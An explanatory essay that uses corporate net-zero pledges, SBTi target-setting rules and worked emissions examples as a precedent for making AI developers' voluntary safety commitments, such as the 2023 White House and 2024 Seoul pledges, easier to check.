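# Interim targets for corporate net-zero pledges as a precedent for AI safety pledges

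## What do net-zero pledges and AI safety commitments promise?

A net-zero pledge is a company's promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to a small amount by a stated year, usually 2050, and to balance what remains by removing carbon dioxide from the air. An AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise about how it will test, secure or limit its models. Companies make both kinds of promise mostly voluntarily, about harms that would fall mostly on other people, and outsiders have trouble telling whether the companies are keeping them.

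Net-zero pledges are older than AI safety commitments, and more standards and institutions have developed around them. More than 11,000 companies have set emissions targets with the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity that writes standards for such targets, according to the SBTi's *Executive Summary* (2026) of its latest standard. People who want AI developers' promises to be easier to check can therefore examine net-zero pledges as a precedent.

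### A net-zero pledge, through one company

Take Frostwick, an invented maker of refrigerators that pledges to reach net zero by 2050.

Before Frostwick can promise to cut its emissions, it has to pick a base year, against which it will measure every later cut, and add up its emissions for that year. Say the year is 2025 and the total is one million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The choice of year matters because it affects how large later cuts appear. If the factory ran at full capacity in 2025 and at half capacity in 2024, later cuts will look larger against a 2025 base year than against a 2024 one.

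The GHG Protocol writes the accounting rules that the SBTi builds on, and its *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the three groups into which the million tonnes fall. Scope 1 covers emissions from Frostwick's own operations, which burn gas in the factory boilers and diesel in the vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat that Frostwick buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the chain of suppliers and customers, in fifteen categories that include making the steel, employees' commutes and the power that the refrigerators use in people's kitchens. In the year it sells a refrigerator, Frostwick counts all the emissions from the power that the refrigerator will use over its expected life.

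Suppose Frostwick's emissions are 40,000 tonnes in scope 1, 60,000 in scope 2 and 900,000 in scope 3. A pledge that left out scope 3 would cover only a tenth of the total, so Frostwick could announce "net zero" while the rest continued. Yet the company has least control over scope 3. It can design a more efficient refrigerator, but it can't decide whether the local power station burns coal. Other companies also count some of the same tonnes. The power station's operator reports them as its scope 1, and the shop that sold the refrigerator reports them as its own scope 3. The GHG Protocol accepts this overlap because each company can reduce the emissions in a different way, but it warns against adding up scope 3 figures across companies.

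At the final date, a company can reach net zero while still emitting some greenhouse gases. The SBTi's *Key Terms* page defines these residual emissions as those a company should still expect to have in its net-zero year after using every available measure, and the charity's standards put them at roughly a tenth of the starting figure. Frostwick must therefore cut its emissions from a million tonnes to about 100,000 by 2050. Under the SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 1.3.1*, it must counterbalance what is left with permanent carbon removal and storage, both in that year and every year afterwards for as long as it goes on emitting.

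Buying carbon credits would be much easier, and perhaps much cheaper. A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of emissions that a project has avoided, reduced or removed, measured against a baseline. For an avoided tonne, the baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. If Frostwick bought a million credits a year from a forest protection scheme and changed nothing else, its boilers would burn as much gas as before and its own accounts would still show a million tonnes of emissions. Its claim to have balanced those emissions would depend on an estimate of how many trees loggers would otherwise have felled.

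For this reason the SBTi treats credits as "a complement and not a substitute" for cuts. *Integrity Matters*, a 2022 report by a United Nations expert group on net-zero pledges, likewise bars companies from counting credits towards interim cuts. Some credits represent carbon that a project has removed from the air, so readers can't tell whether a claim is sound from the word "credit" alone. Frostwick has to show that it cut its emissions by 90% and that durable removals balance the remaining 10%.

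Despite these complications, the finished pledge has a unit, a starting figure, an end figure and a year. In 2050, anyone with accurate accounts could check whether Frostwick had kept it.

### What AI developers promised in 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration brokered the first big set of AI safety commitments. There were eight of them, and seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to them in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

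The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised:

- to red-team their models, that is, to have people inside and outside the company attack them in search of dangerous behaviour;
- to work towards sharing information about risks with governments and with each other;
- to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it;
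- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- to report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
- to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments has a calendar date. The companies adopted them immediately and intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which is the closest the document comes to setting an end point.

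Some of the promises can be checked. The companies undertook to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" within the scope of the agreement, and the reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. After a release, anyone can look for the report, though people can still argue over what counts as "significant". The promise on societal risks, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", is harder to check because it's hard to say what would break it. A company that added one employee to its trust and safety team could say it had complied.

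The promise on model weights is fairly exact: companies will limit access to staff whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats. The difficulty here is different, because outsiders cannot see whether companies do these things, and the July agreement created no inspector to check. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day of the agreement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

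Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found that the promises as written "do not provide decidable criteria" for saying that a company had fulfilled them. They first had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and some of the vagueness remained. One indicator, for example, is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams.

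The July text also applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" refers to the frontier at any given time, a company that always stayed just behind the leader would have no obligations under most of the listed commitments. Wang and colleagues record that the September version instead compared models with the signatory's own most advanced model.

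In May 2024, ten months after the first Washington agreement, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. There were again sixteen original signatories, including several companies that had not joined the Washington agreement, such as Samsung, Naver, Mistral AI, G42 and Zhipu.ai. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones.

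The Seoul commitments set a deadline for companies to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. They agreed to do so "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco* reported that the French summit was planned for February 2025, so by the end of that month an outsider could check whether each company had published a framework.

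The promised contents of the document are harder to check. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the severe risks posed by a model would be "deemed intolerable" and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most important promise in either agreement, and it has no date because it applies only if a model becomes too dangerous. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which provides a test of sorts. But each company sets the thresholds it will be judged against, with input from governments only "as appropriate".

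Other parts of the Seoul commitments are worded as loosely as the Washington ones. Companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk, but the text sets no amount or date. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders take part.

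### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A few safety frameworks like those called for at Seoul already existed. A safety framework is a published policy that states which safeguards a developer will require of itself if its models develop particular dangerous capabilities. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it would need stronger security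 and tighter controls on its use. Meta's framework goes further at its top threshold, committing the company to stop development if a model reaches the critical level of risk and Meta cannot mitigate that risk.

An if-then commitment falls due when a model reaches a stated capability, rather than on a calendar date. This makes sense because nobody can say in which year a model will be able to help a novice build a weapon, so a deadline for the matching safeguard would come too early or too late. The drawback is that the commitment may require nothing for years, and the company that made it generally also runs the evaluations that would trigger it.

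Even so, some AI safety commitments have started to include dates. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. It also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risk of catastrophe from its models. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub that these reports come out every three to six months and are subject to review by independent outside parties. The company calls the framework voluntary and keeps a separate document for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with other regulations.

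### Three devices and the evasions they are meant to stop

Catherine McKenna, who chaired the UN expert group, complained that too many net-zero pledges were "little more than empty slogans and hype" (IISD, *Experts Issue Guide to Prevent Net Zero Greenwashing by Non-State Actors*). Climate campaigners and standard-setters have pressed companies to accept three measures that make it harder to get away with empty pledges.

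An interim target is a quantified goal due well before the final date, meant to stop a company from putting off the work. Without one, Frostwick's present managers could do nothing until 2045 and leave all the cuts to their successors. A straight line from a million tonnes in 2025 to 100,000 in 2050 passes through 820,000 tonnes in 2030. If Frostwick adopts that figure as a target, people can see whether the present managers miss it. The United Nations group wanted targets for 2025, 2030 and 2035. The SBTi calls its version a near-term target and sets it over five years.

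In target validation, an outside body checks that a company's target meets a published standard before the company acts on the target. Without this check, Frostwick could set an easy target by leaving out scope 3 emissions, choosing a favourable base year or planning to buy credits where it should cut emissions. Validation differs from assurance, which is an independent check of the data a company reports, similar to an audit of its accounts. A company with a validated target can still publish wrong figures about its progress.

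Annual disclosure means reporting publicly, every year, on results against each target. It is meant to stop a company from missing a target in silence or removing it from its website without notice. Disclosure matters more now that the SBTi has adopted what it calls a best-efforts basis. The SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) FAQ explains that a company may miss its target and stay in the scheme, provided that it used the means it had and is open about the gap and about what stood in its way. Under such a rule, a company that hides why it missed its target has broken the terms.

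Wang and colleagues have already recommended something close to yearly disclosure for AI: companies would publish a report six months after signing a set of commitments, saying what they did about each one. Disclosure looks easy to transfer, since a company can report on almost any promise, even a vague one. But an interim target also needs a quantity that can be partway to its final value, and a validator needs a published standard to check the target against. Frostwick's pledge meets both requirements, because it is measured in tonnes and the SBTi publishes a standard. A developer that has promised to halt if its model becomes too dangerous has set its own threshold and has no date to meet. Do interim targets, outside validation and yearly disclosure work for promises like that, or only for those that resemble a climate pledge?

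## Why did critics say a promise for 2050 was not enough?

By December 2020, net-zero targets covered at least two-thirds of the world economy, but some of the people counting them were worried. Four of them, from Oxford University and a British non-profit called the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), supported the goal but wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Net zero* that a pledge "doesn't cut a single tonne of emissions". They complained that many pledges lacked a plan, a commitment to report progress and a clear statement of which emissions they covered. That same week, a group of scientists went further, arguing that targets several decades away distracted from the cuts that were needed immediately.

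Only one of the critics' objections depends on climate science. The others would apply to almost any promise that falls due in thirty years.

### The same end date can allow twice the emissions

Carbon dioxide from human activity stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the total that people have ever emitted rather than on the amount they emit in any one year. *Net zero targets in science and policy* (Rogelj, 2023) traces this finding to a series of papers from the late 2000s. If warming is proportional to the running total, any limit on warming implies a limit on that total, which climate scientists call a carbon budget. Emissions must eventually fall to net zero for the total to stop growing, but a net-zero date doesn't determine how large the total will be by then.

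Two invented companies, Earlham and Latimer, each emit one million tonnes (1 Mt) of carbon dioxide in 2020 and promise to emit nothing by 2050. Earlham halves its emissions by 2030 and then cuts the rest by an equal amount each year. Latimer keeps emitting 1 Mt a year until 2040 and makes all its cuts in the last ten years.

| Period | Earlham emits | Latimer emits |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2030 | 7.5 Mt | 10 Mt |
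| 2030–2040 | 3.75 Mt | 10 Mt |
| 2040–2050 | 1.25 Mt | 5 Mt |
| Total | 12.5 Mt | 25 Mt |

Earlham averages 0.75 Mt a year in the first decade and 0.25 Mt a year over the next two, for a total of 12.5 Mt. Latimer emits 1 Mt a year for twenty years and then averages 0.5 Mt a year for ten, for a total of 25 Mt. Both companies keep their promise, but Latimer emits twice as much and causes about twice as much warming. By the middle of 2032, Latimer has already emitted as much as Earlham will in all thirty years.

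If Latimer had also promised to halve its emissions by 2030, cut steadily to meet that target, and then done nothing more until 2040, its total emissions would have been 15 Mt. That one interim target would have removed 10 Mt of the 12.5 Mt gap despite the ten-year pause, because an early cut lowers emissions in every later year.

For this reason, ShareAction's *Clearing the Smoke*, a review of interim targets at investment firms, calls the journey to net zero "just as important as the destination." The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had said in 2018 that for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, the world had to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The four Oxford and ECIU writers pointed out that far fewer governments and companies had committed to the 2030 target than to the 2050 one.

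The arithmetic is simplest for carbon dioxide. Methane breaks down much sooner, so a tonne of it emitted in 2020 has less effect on the temperature in 2050. A company that sells gas or raises cattle would need a more complicated calculation than Latimer's.

### The people who promise will have left

A chief executive who was 55 in 2020 will be 85 in 2050, and will have handed the emissions cuts to successors long before then. Companies do keep some long promises after the people who made them have retired, such as repaying thirty-year bonds. But bondholders can sue, and most bonds pay interest every year, so a missed payment reveals trouble early. A voluntary net-zero pledge has no creditors to enforce it, and without an interim target, the company has no deadline to meet for decades.

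Black, Cullen and colleagues (2021) assessed net-zero targets around the world in *Taking Stock*, and looked for interim targets "on timescales of planning cycles to assure accountability". Such a target falls due while the managers who drew up the plan may still be in their jobs. Sweden's climate law applies similar thinking to politicians. It requires the government to report on progress in each annual budget and to write a new action plan every four years, the same interval as the country's general elections.

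Some decisions can't wait for the final date. When the shipping company Maersk pledged in 2018 to reach net zero by 2050, it said that its first carbon-free ships had to be running by 2030 because ships last at least twenty years. It later brought the date for its first carbon-neutral container ship forward to 2023. An oil-burning ship that enters service in 2040 could still be burning oil in 2060. A company that looked only at the 2050 deadline could therefore miss it by buying oil-burning ships in 2035, and the managers who bought them might never learn of the failure.

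### A late starter looks just like a defaulter

Until 2040, Latimer's emissions are identical to those of a company that never intends to cut anything. If asked in 2035 why its emissions haven't fallen, Latimer could answer that it is waiting for cheaper technology. That might be true, and nothing in its accounts could disprove it until two-thirds of the period had passed.

Net Zero Tracker is a database of targets run by Oxford Net Zero, the ECIU and two other research groups. Its *About & Contact* (2024) says the project exists because targets had multiplied so quickly that people couldn't tell the ones with robust plans from "mere rhetoric". This also hurts sincere companies, since a company that starts late but intends to keep its word has no way to show it.

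An interim target separates the two kinds of company only if meeting it takes some effort. If Latimer had promised a 5% cut by 2030, it might have met that target by installing more efficient light bulbs, and nobody would have learned much about its plans for the other 95%.

### What "net" leaves open

Unless its pledge rules out carbon credits, Latimer could find in 2040 that the cuts are too expensive and buy credits instead, without changing its pledge.

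*Taking Stock* found that most pledges did not make clear whether they allowed the use of credits. Of the 417 companies with net-zero targets in the assessment, 33 ruled credits out and 87 set conditions on their use. Sweden was the only country to specify a maximum share for credits, at 15% of the effort towards its 2045 target.

Even sound offset credits are too scarce for every company to rely on them. Black and colleagues cite a Greenpeace estimate that two companies, the oil producer Eni and the airline group IAG, could use up as much as 12% of the offsetting available worldwide from new forests. Each company's plan might look feasible by itself even if all the plans together needed more land than exists. Vague pledges hide this conflict because nobody can add up quantities that companies haven't stated.

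### What the assessments found

*Taking Stock*, by Black and colleagues, covers the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, every country, and nearly 2,000 regions and cities. Student volunteers at Oxford helped search public documents in various languages, and the data end in December 2020.

Of the 417 companies with targets, 244 had an interim target, 277 had some mechanism for reporting progress and 210 had published a plan. Those figures aren't terrible, since most of the pledges were only a year or two old. But only 110 companies, about a quarter, met all the minimum criteria that the researchers took from Race to Zero, a UN campaign that recruits companies, cities and regions. The criteria require a pledge from the head of the organisation to reach net zero by mid-century, a plan with an interim target for the current decade, immediate action and yearly reporting. When the researchers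 added tests for scope 3 emissions and for limits on credits, only 11 companies still qualified.

The researchers recorded whether a company had an interim target but did not judge whether the target was steep enough to lead to zero. A company that had promised Latimer's 5% would have counted among the 244, so that figure is best read as an upper limit on how many companies had a useful target.

In 2021 Joeri Rogelj and three colleagues published a checklist in *Nature* of what a good target should contain. Rogelj later described it as ten points for making targets transparent, rigorous, fair and credible. Rogelj also gave a reason to doubt the distant targets that countries had set, which was that in many cases their policies for 2030 did not put them on a believable path to net zero.

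NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2022) covered only 25 multinationals but examined their pledges much more closely. Their combined emissions in 2019 were about 2.7 billion tonnes, roughly 5% of the world's total. All 25 had a net-zero, zero-emission or carbon-neutral target, but only Maersk, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom had clearly committed to cutting emissions by more than 90% across their own operations, suppliers and customers.

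Twelve of the companies had no specific emissions cut behind their headline pledge. The other thirteen had committed to an average cut of 40%, and at least five companies promised less than 15%, often because they had left out emissions from suppliers or customers. Together, the specific commitments added up to less than a fifth of the 2.7 billion tonnes. Nineteen companies already planned to rely on offsetting, mostly by storing carbon in forests and other living stores, where fire or logging can release it again.

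Fifteen of the 25 companies prominently reported interim targets, a similar share to the one in *Taking Stock*. NewClimate Institute found that these targets promised an average cut of 23% between 2019 and 2030. Cutting emissions in a straight line from 2019 to zero in 2050 would mean a cut of about 35% by 2030. The average interim target was therefore slower than a straight line and left steeper cuts for later, as Latimer did.

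Carbon Market Watch's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2022* (2022) summarises the ratings that it and NewClimate Institute gave to the pledges of 25 giant companies. One pledge had "reasonable integrity" and most had low or very low integrity. The ratings involve judgement, and the companies are not a random sample of all those with pledges. The missing numbers are harder to dispute, because readers can't know how much a company plans to cut if it hasn't said.

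Companies' near-term plans have remained weaker than their long-term pledges. Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed by 2030 to keep Paris Agreement alive* describes a later study of 51 of the world's largest companies, which planned a median cut of about 30% by 2030. That is better than the earlier average of 23%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the samples differ and one is a median. In another analysis from the London School of Economics (LSE), 56% of companies failed to align with the Paris climate goals for 2050, and about three-quarters failed for 2027–28 and for 2035.

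### The case for pledging first and tightening later

Thomas Hale, an Oxford professor of public policy, helped write both *Taking Stock* and the December 2020 complaint. He also argued for letting voluntary promises come first. *Governing net zero* (Hale, 2021) describes a "conveyor belt" that carries good practice from volunteers into law.

New rules start in voluntary schemes such as the SBTi, which can experiment and change their rules quickly, partly because only willing companies join. Campaigns such as Race to Zero then compare the schemes and turn away weak ones. More than half of the schemes that had applied by late 2021 had failed to get in, according to Hale, who chaired the panel that judged them. The UN expert group that reported in 2022 does similar sorting. Next, bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turn the better practices into standards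 for companies everywhere, and finally governments write them into law. When a rule causes problems at a later stage, the voluntary schemes can work on a better version.

Rules become more binding as they move from voluntary pledges toward law, but they also become slower to change and easier for fossil fuel companies to weaken. A government that tried to start with a strict law might get a weak one, or none. Hale argues that companies that have already pledged make the strict law easier to pass, since they have shown that it's feasible and may want their competitors to face the same rules.

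The main example is climate reporting. Companies began disclosing their climate risks voluntarily, through non-profits. The G20 countries' Financial Stability Board then adopted the idea and set up a task force to refine it, and national regulators later started to make disclosure compulsory. When the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy published *The Net-Zero Governance Conveyor Belt*, Hale's longer version of the argument, places with nearly half of global GDP required some form of climate disclosure or had scheduled a requirement. This is good evidence that voluntary reporting can become compulsory, but weaker evidence that voluntary targets can, because publishing an emissions figure costs a company much less than halving its emissions.

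The actions of some governments give some support to the idea that a distant target can lead to stronger near-term ones. Britain made its 2050 target law in June 2019 and raised its 2030 target to match in December 2020. The European Union also raised its 2030 target within about a year of proposing net zero for 2050. Black and colleagues treat both as examples of a long-term goal driving action, although the order of events can't show that the 2030 targets would have stayed the same without it.

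Vagueness also has a more sympathetic explanation. In 2020 a cement maker could not know which technologies would be cheap in 2040, and Hale points out that science offers no single right path for a given company. *Taking Stock* notes that President Kennedy gave NASA a decade to reach the Moon before anyone knew how to do it. That comparison supports setting a distant goal, but it is a weaker defense of saying nothing about the years in between, because NASA had less than ten years and a company with a 2050 pledge had thirty.

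Net-zero pledges became more common, whether or not they became stricter. In *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, a successor to *Taking Stock*, Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025) counted 1,245 large listed companies with net-zero targets, three times as many as in 2020. By November 2026, 64% of the world's largest companies had such targets, representing about $40 trillion in annual revenue, according to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026). Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) reports that new target-setting has stalled, but that 92% of the governments and companies in its database kept the same or a similar target status despite a political backlash. They would probably have abandoned their targets faster if the norm had no influence on them.

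The quality of pledges has improved much more slowly. In the 2025 count, 90 of the 1,245 companies, or 7%, met minimum requirements on both procedure and substance. The nearest equivalent in 2020 is the 11 of 417 companies, a little under 3%, that passed the basic tests as well as those on scope 3 and credits. The criteria have changed since, so the comparison is rough. Straub and colleagues also report that the European Union has weakened or delayed two of its main laws on corporate climate accountability.

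Hale's argument is strongest when pledges tighten quickly, because delay uses up the carbon budget. The share of companies with a sound pledge took about five years to rise from about 3% to 7%. In that time, Latimer would have emitted another 5 Mt, which is 40% of everything Earlham will emit by 2050.

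## How is an interim emissions target calculated?

In the early 2010s, companies often set emissions targets by choosing a number that sounded good. Galya Tsonkova, an environment manager at the drinks bottler Coca-Cola HBC, recalls in UN Global Compact's *Over 150 Companies Commit to Set Ambitious Science-Based Emissions Reduction Targets* that firms "would just pick a round figure", such as 20%, 30% or 40%. Outsiders could not easily tell how ambitious such a target was.

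Four organisations set up the SBTi to replace the round figures with calculated ones: CDP, which collects environmental data from companies; the UN Global Compact, a UN scheme for responsible business; the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group; and WWF, a conservation charity. They launched their campaign in Paris on 20 May 2015 and hoped to recruit 100 companies by the end of the year, according to WRI's *Campaign launches to close the gap between corporate GHG reduction goals* (2015). A report published the same day assessed 70 of the largest listed emitters and found that only 28 had targets as steep as the science required, according to WRI's *This is Leadership*.

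By the UN climate conference in Paris that December, 114 companies had signed up, but they had only promised to set a target. WRI's *114 Companies Commit to Set Ambitious Science-Based Emissions Reduction Targets, Surpassing Goal* records that the SBTi had so far approved the targets of ten.

### From a temperature to a tonnage

The calculation starts with a limit on warming, which was 2°C in 2015 and is now usually 1.5°C. Modellers work out how emissions could fall each year without exceeding the carbon budget for that limit. They call the resulting curve a pathway, and it can cover the whole world or a single industry such as cement. The last step is to turn the pathway into a target for one company.

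In draft technical rules for its newest standard, the SBTi (2026) calls this last step the "method" and keeps it separate from the pathway. The distinction matters because physics and economics can narrow down the pathway, but dividing the work among companies requires a judgement about what is fair and practical.

The simplest method is to ask every company to cut its emissions by the same percentage. This needs very little data and is hard to game, but it treats fast-growing and shrinking companies alike and makes no allowance for industries in which cuts are harder.

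### The formula in version 1

The SBTi published version 1 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard in October 2021. Near-term targets under the standard run for five to ten years. BSR's *The New SBTi Standard Places Science at the Heart of Corporate Net-Zero* explains that scope 1 and 2 targets must be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, while scope 3 targets need only be consistent with keeping it well below 2°C.

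Companies can leave some emissions out of their near-term targets. According to a summary by the Chancery Lane Project, which drafts climate clauses for contracts, a near-term target must cover at least 95% of scope 1 and 2 emissions, and at least 67% of scope 3 emissions if scope 3 makes up 40% or more of the total. Frostwick, the refrigerator maker, emits 100,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 and 900,000 in scope 3, so it would have to cover at least 95,000 and 603,000 tonnes respectively. It could leave out the other 302,000 tonnes, about 30% of its emissions.

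For scopes 1 and 2, the standard calculation was a straight line:

target = base × (1 − 0.042 × years)

Latimer, the company that put off its cuts until 2040, emitted 1,000,000 tonnes in 2020. This example assumes that all of it was scope 1. Cutting 4.2% of the 2020 amount each year for ten years gives a total cut of 42%, so Latimer's target for 2030 would have been 580,000 tonnes. Earlham, which halves its emissions by 2030, would have beaten that target by 80,000 tonnes.

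The 4.2% is a share of the base-year emissions, so the company has to cut the same 42,000 tonnes every year. If it cut 4.2% of the previous year's emissions instead, the cuts would shrink as the total fell, and it would still emit about 651,000 tonnes in 2030.

A cut of 4.2% a year comes to 42% over ten years. This is close to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's more recent figure for the global cut needed by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5°C, which Trellis' *After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned* (2026) gives as 43%. For scope 3, the minimum rate was 2.5% a year.

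### What changed in April 2026

The formula worked well for companies with a 2020 base year. For later base years, the SBTi had added an adjustment that kept the total cut by 2030 at about 42%, however few years remained. A company with a 2025 base year had to cut 8.4% a year, and one with a 2026 base year 10.5%. If the rule had continued, a company with a 2028 base year would have needed to cut 21% a year.

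Erin Williamson of the consultancy Trio told Trellis that five to ten of the companies Trio works with had recently walked away from the SBTi because of the steep emissions cuts it requires.

On 14 April 2026, the SBTi changed the calculation for new targets. The SBTi (2026) sets out the equations in a method appendix, and their core is one division:

yearly rate = total cut required ÷ years left until the net-zero year

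Scope 1 emissions must fall by 90% by 2050, which is 3.6% a year over the 25 years from 2025. Scope 2 emissions must fall by 100% by 2040, or 6.67% a year over 15 years, because the pathways assume that the world's power stations will have stopped emitting by then. A company with a combined target for both scopes uses a weighted average of the two rates. If the calculated rate is below 4.2% a year, the company must use 4.2%.

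The effect on a company with a 2025 base year depends on its mix of emissions.

| Emissions in scopes 1 and 2 | Cut by 2030, old rule | Cut by 2030, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| All scope 1 | 42% | 21% |
| Half scope 1, half scope 2 | 42% | 26% |
| All scope 2 | 42% | 33% |

Frostwick has 40,000 tonnes of emissions in scope 1 and 60,000 in scope 2, so its reduction rate is about 5.4% a year. It would have to cut its emissions to 72,800 tonnes by 2030, compared with 58,000 under the old rule.

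When it announced the change, the SBTi (2026) stressed that companies must still reach net zero by 2050 and that the 4.2% minimum still applies. Both statements are true, but a company that starts in 2025 now has to make at least five years' worth of cuts in five years, instead of the ten years' worth that the old rule would have required.

A company that has delayed cutting its emissions can get an easier target by choosing a later base year, because the new equations apply the minimum rate from that year. Latimer emitted 1,000,000 tonnes in 2020 and the same in 2025. If it uses 2020 as its base year, it must cut its emissions to 580,000 tonnes by 2030. If it uses 2025, it must cut them only to 790,000. The later base year therefore lets Latimer emit 210,000 more tonnes a year by 2030.

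The SBTi argues that the old rates went beyond what was technically feasible and what a path to net zero by 2050 needed. That's reasonable, since a target that companies refuse to adopt doesn't cut emissions. But the label is a problem. Pierre-Victor Morales-Aubry of the Carbon Trust, which advises organisations on reaching net zero, told Trellis that people still speak of "1.5-degree-aligned targets". The phrase implies that warming would stay within 1.5°C if everyone set such targets and met them, which he said "might no longer be true". If every company resembled Latimer and cut 21% by 2030, the world would fall far short of the 43% cut.

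The SBTi also gave no warning. It emailed companies that were waiting for approval, but made no wider announcement until 29 April. Claire Taylor, also of the Carbon Trust, expected frustration among companies that had just struggled to win internal support for a much steeper target.

### When emissions rise and the target is still met

All the targets described so far are absolute, meaning they limit a company's total emissions. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel.

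Suppose a steelmaker produces 1 million tonnes of steel a year and emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each, or 2 million tonnes in all. It promises to cut its emissions per tonne of steel (its emissions intensity) by 20%, to 1.6 tonnes. It meets that target, but over the same period its output grows to 1.5 million tonnes of steel a year, so its total emissions rise by 20%, to 2.4 million tonnes.

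Total emissions may still have fallen even though the steelmaker's rose. If the extra half a million tonnes of steel replaced steel from a rival that emitted 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the rival's emissions fell by 1.25 million tonnes while the steelmaker's rose by 0.4 million. An absolute target would have discouraged the steelmaker from taking that business, even though the two companies together now emit less. If the extra steel met new demand instead, total emissions rose.

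The SBTi has offered an intensity method since its launch. Its 2015 announcement, *Campaign launches to close the gap between corporate GHG reduction goals*, introduced the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach for energy-intensive industries. The method measures the gap between a company's current emissions intensity and the level its whole industry should reach by the net-zero year, then closes that gap over time, so a dirty steelmaker has to improve faster than a clean one.

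For a company's own emissions, the calculation also uses its forecast of future output, so that the companies' shares add up to the industry's carbon budget. The shares add up only if the companies' combined output matches the output assumed in the pathway. If the industry sells more steel than the modellers expected, every steelmaker could meet its intensity target while the industry exceeded its carbon budget.

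### The target-setting rules of version 2.0

The SBTi published version 2.0 of the standard on 11 June 2026. Companies can submit targets under it from February 2027 and must use it for all new targets from February 2028, according to the SBTi's timetable. Until then they can still use version 1.3.1.

The SBTi (2026) now sorts companies into two categories and excuses smaller ones, especially in poorer countries, from some requirements. Frostwick's scope 1 and 2 emissions exceed 10,000 tonnes, so it would be in the stricter Category A if its parent company is in a high-income country. It would then have to set separate targets for scopes 1, 2 and 3, so buying clean electricity could no longer make up for slow progress on its boilers.

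Near-term targets last five years, although a company's first one may be shorter to fit its business cycle. At the start of each cycle, the company takes the most recent year with full data as its new base year. It may use another year only if the latest one misrepresents the business, and it has to explain why. Latimer could therefore no longer choose between 2020 and 2025, but the rule gives it 2025, the year that favours it. The draft method calculates the target from present emissions "regardless of past cumulative emissions", and its formula has no 4.2% minimum. With a straight line to zero in 2050, Latimer would have to cut its emissions to 800,000 tonnes by 2030.

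For scope 1, a company can choose among three methods.

**Absolute reduction** draws a straight line from today's emissions to the residual level in the net-zero year. If a company has several kinds of activity, it draws a line for each and adds them up. The SBTi's draft includes an invented firm that emits 80 tonnes from making cement and 20 from making machinery. The cement emissions must fall to 5 tonnes by 2050, which is 3 tonnes a year, and the machinery emissions to zero by 2040, which is about 1.3 tonnes a year. After five years the firm should be emitting about 78 tonnes. (The draft prints 73.4, because it takes 15 from 80 and gets 60.)

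Under this method, only the final year counts towards the target. A company that promised to cut its annual emissions from 1,000 tonnes to 800 over five years could stay at 1,000 for four years, make the whole cut in the fifth and still meet the target. It would emit about 9% more over the five years than a company that cut steadily.

**Intensity reduction** applies the sectoral approach to industries for which the SBTi has a pathway, including steel, cement, shipping and aviation.

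**Asset transition** is new and meant for companies whose emissions fall in steps. Suppose nearly all of Frostwick's 40,000 tonnes of scope 1 emissions come from two equal boilers, one of which will wear out in 2032. A straight line to zero would require a cut of 8,000 tonnes by 2030. Frostwick would have to scrap a working boiler two years early or cut emissions elsewhere, although replacing the boiler in 2032 would save about 20,000 tonnes at once. Under an asset plan, it lists its equipment and schedules when to clean up or retire each item.

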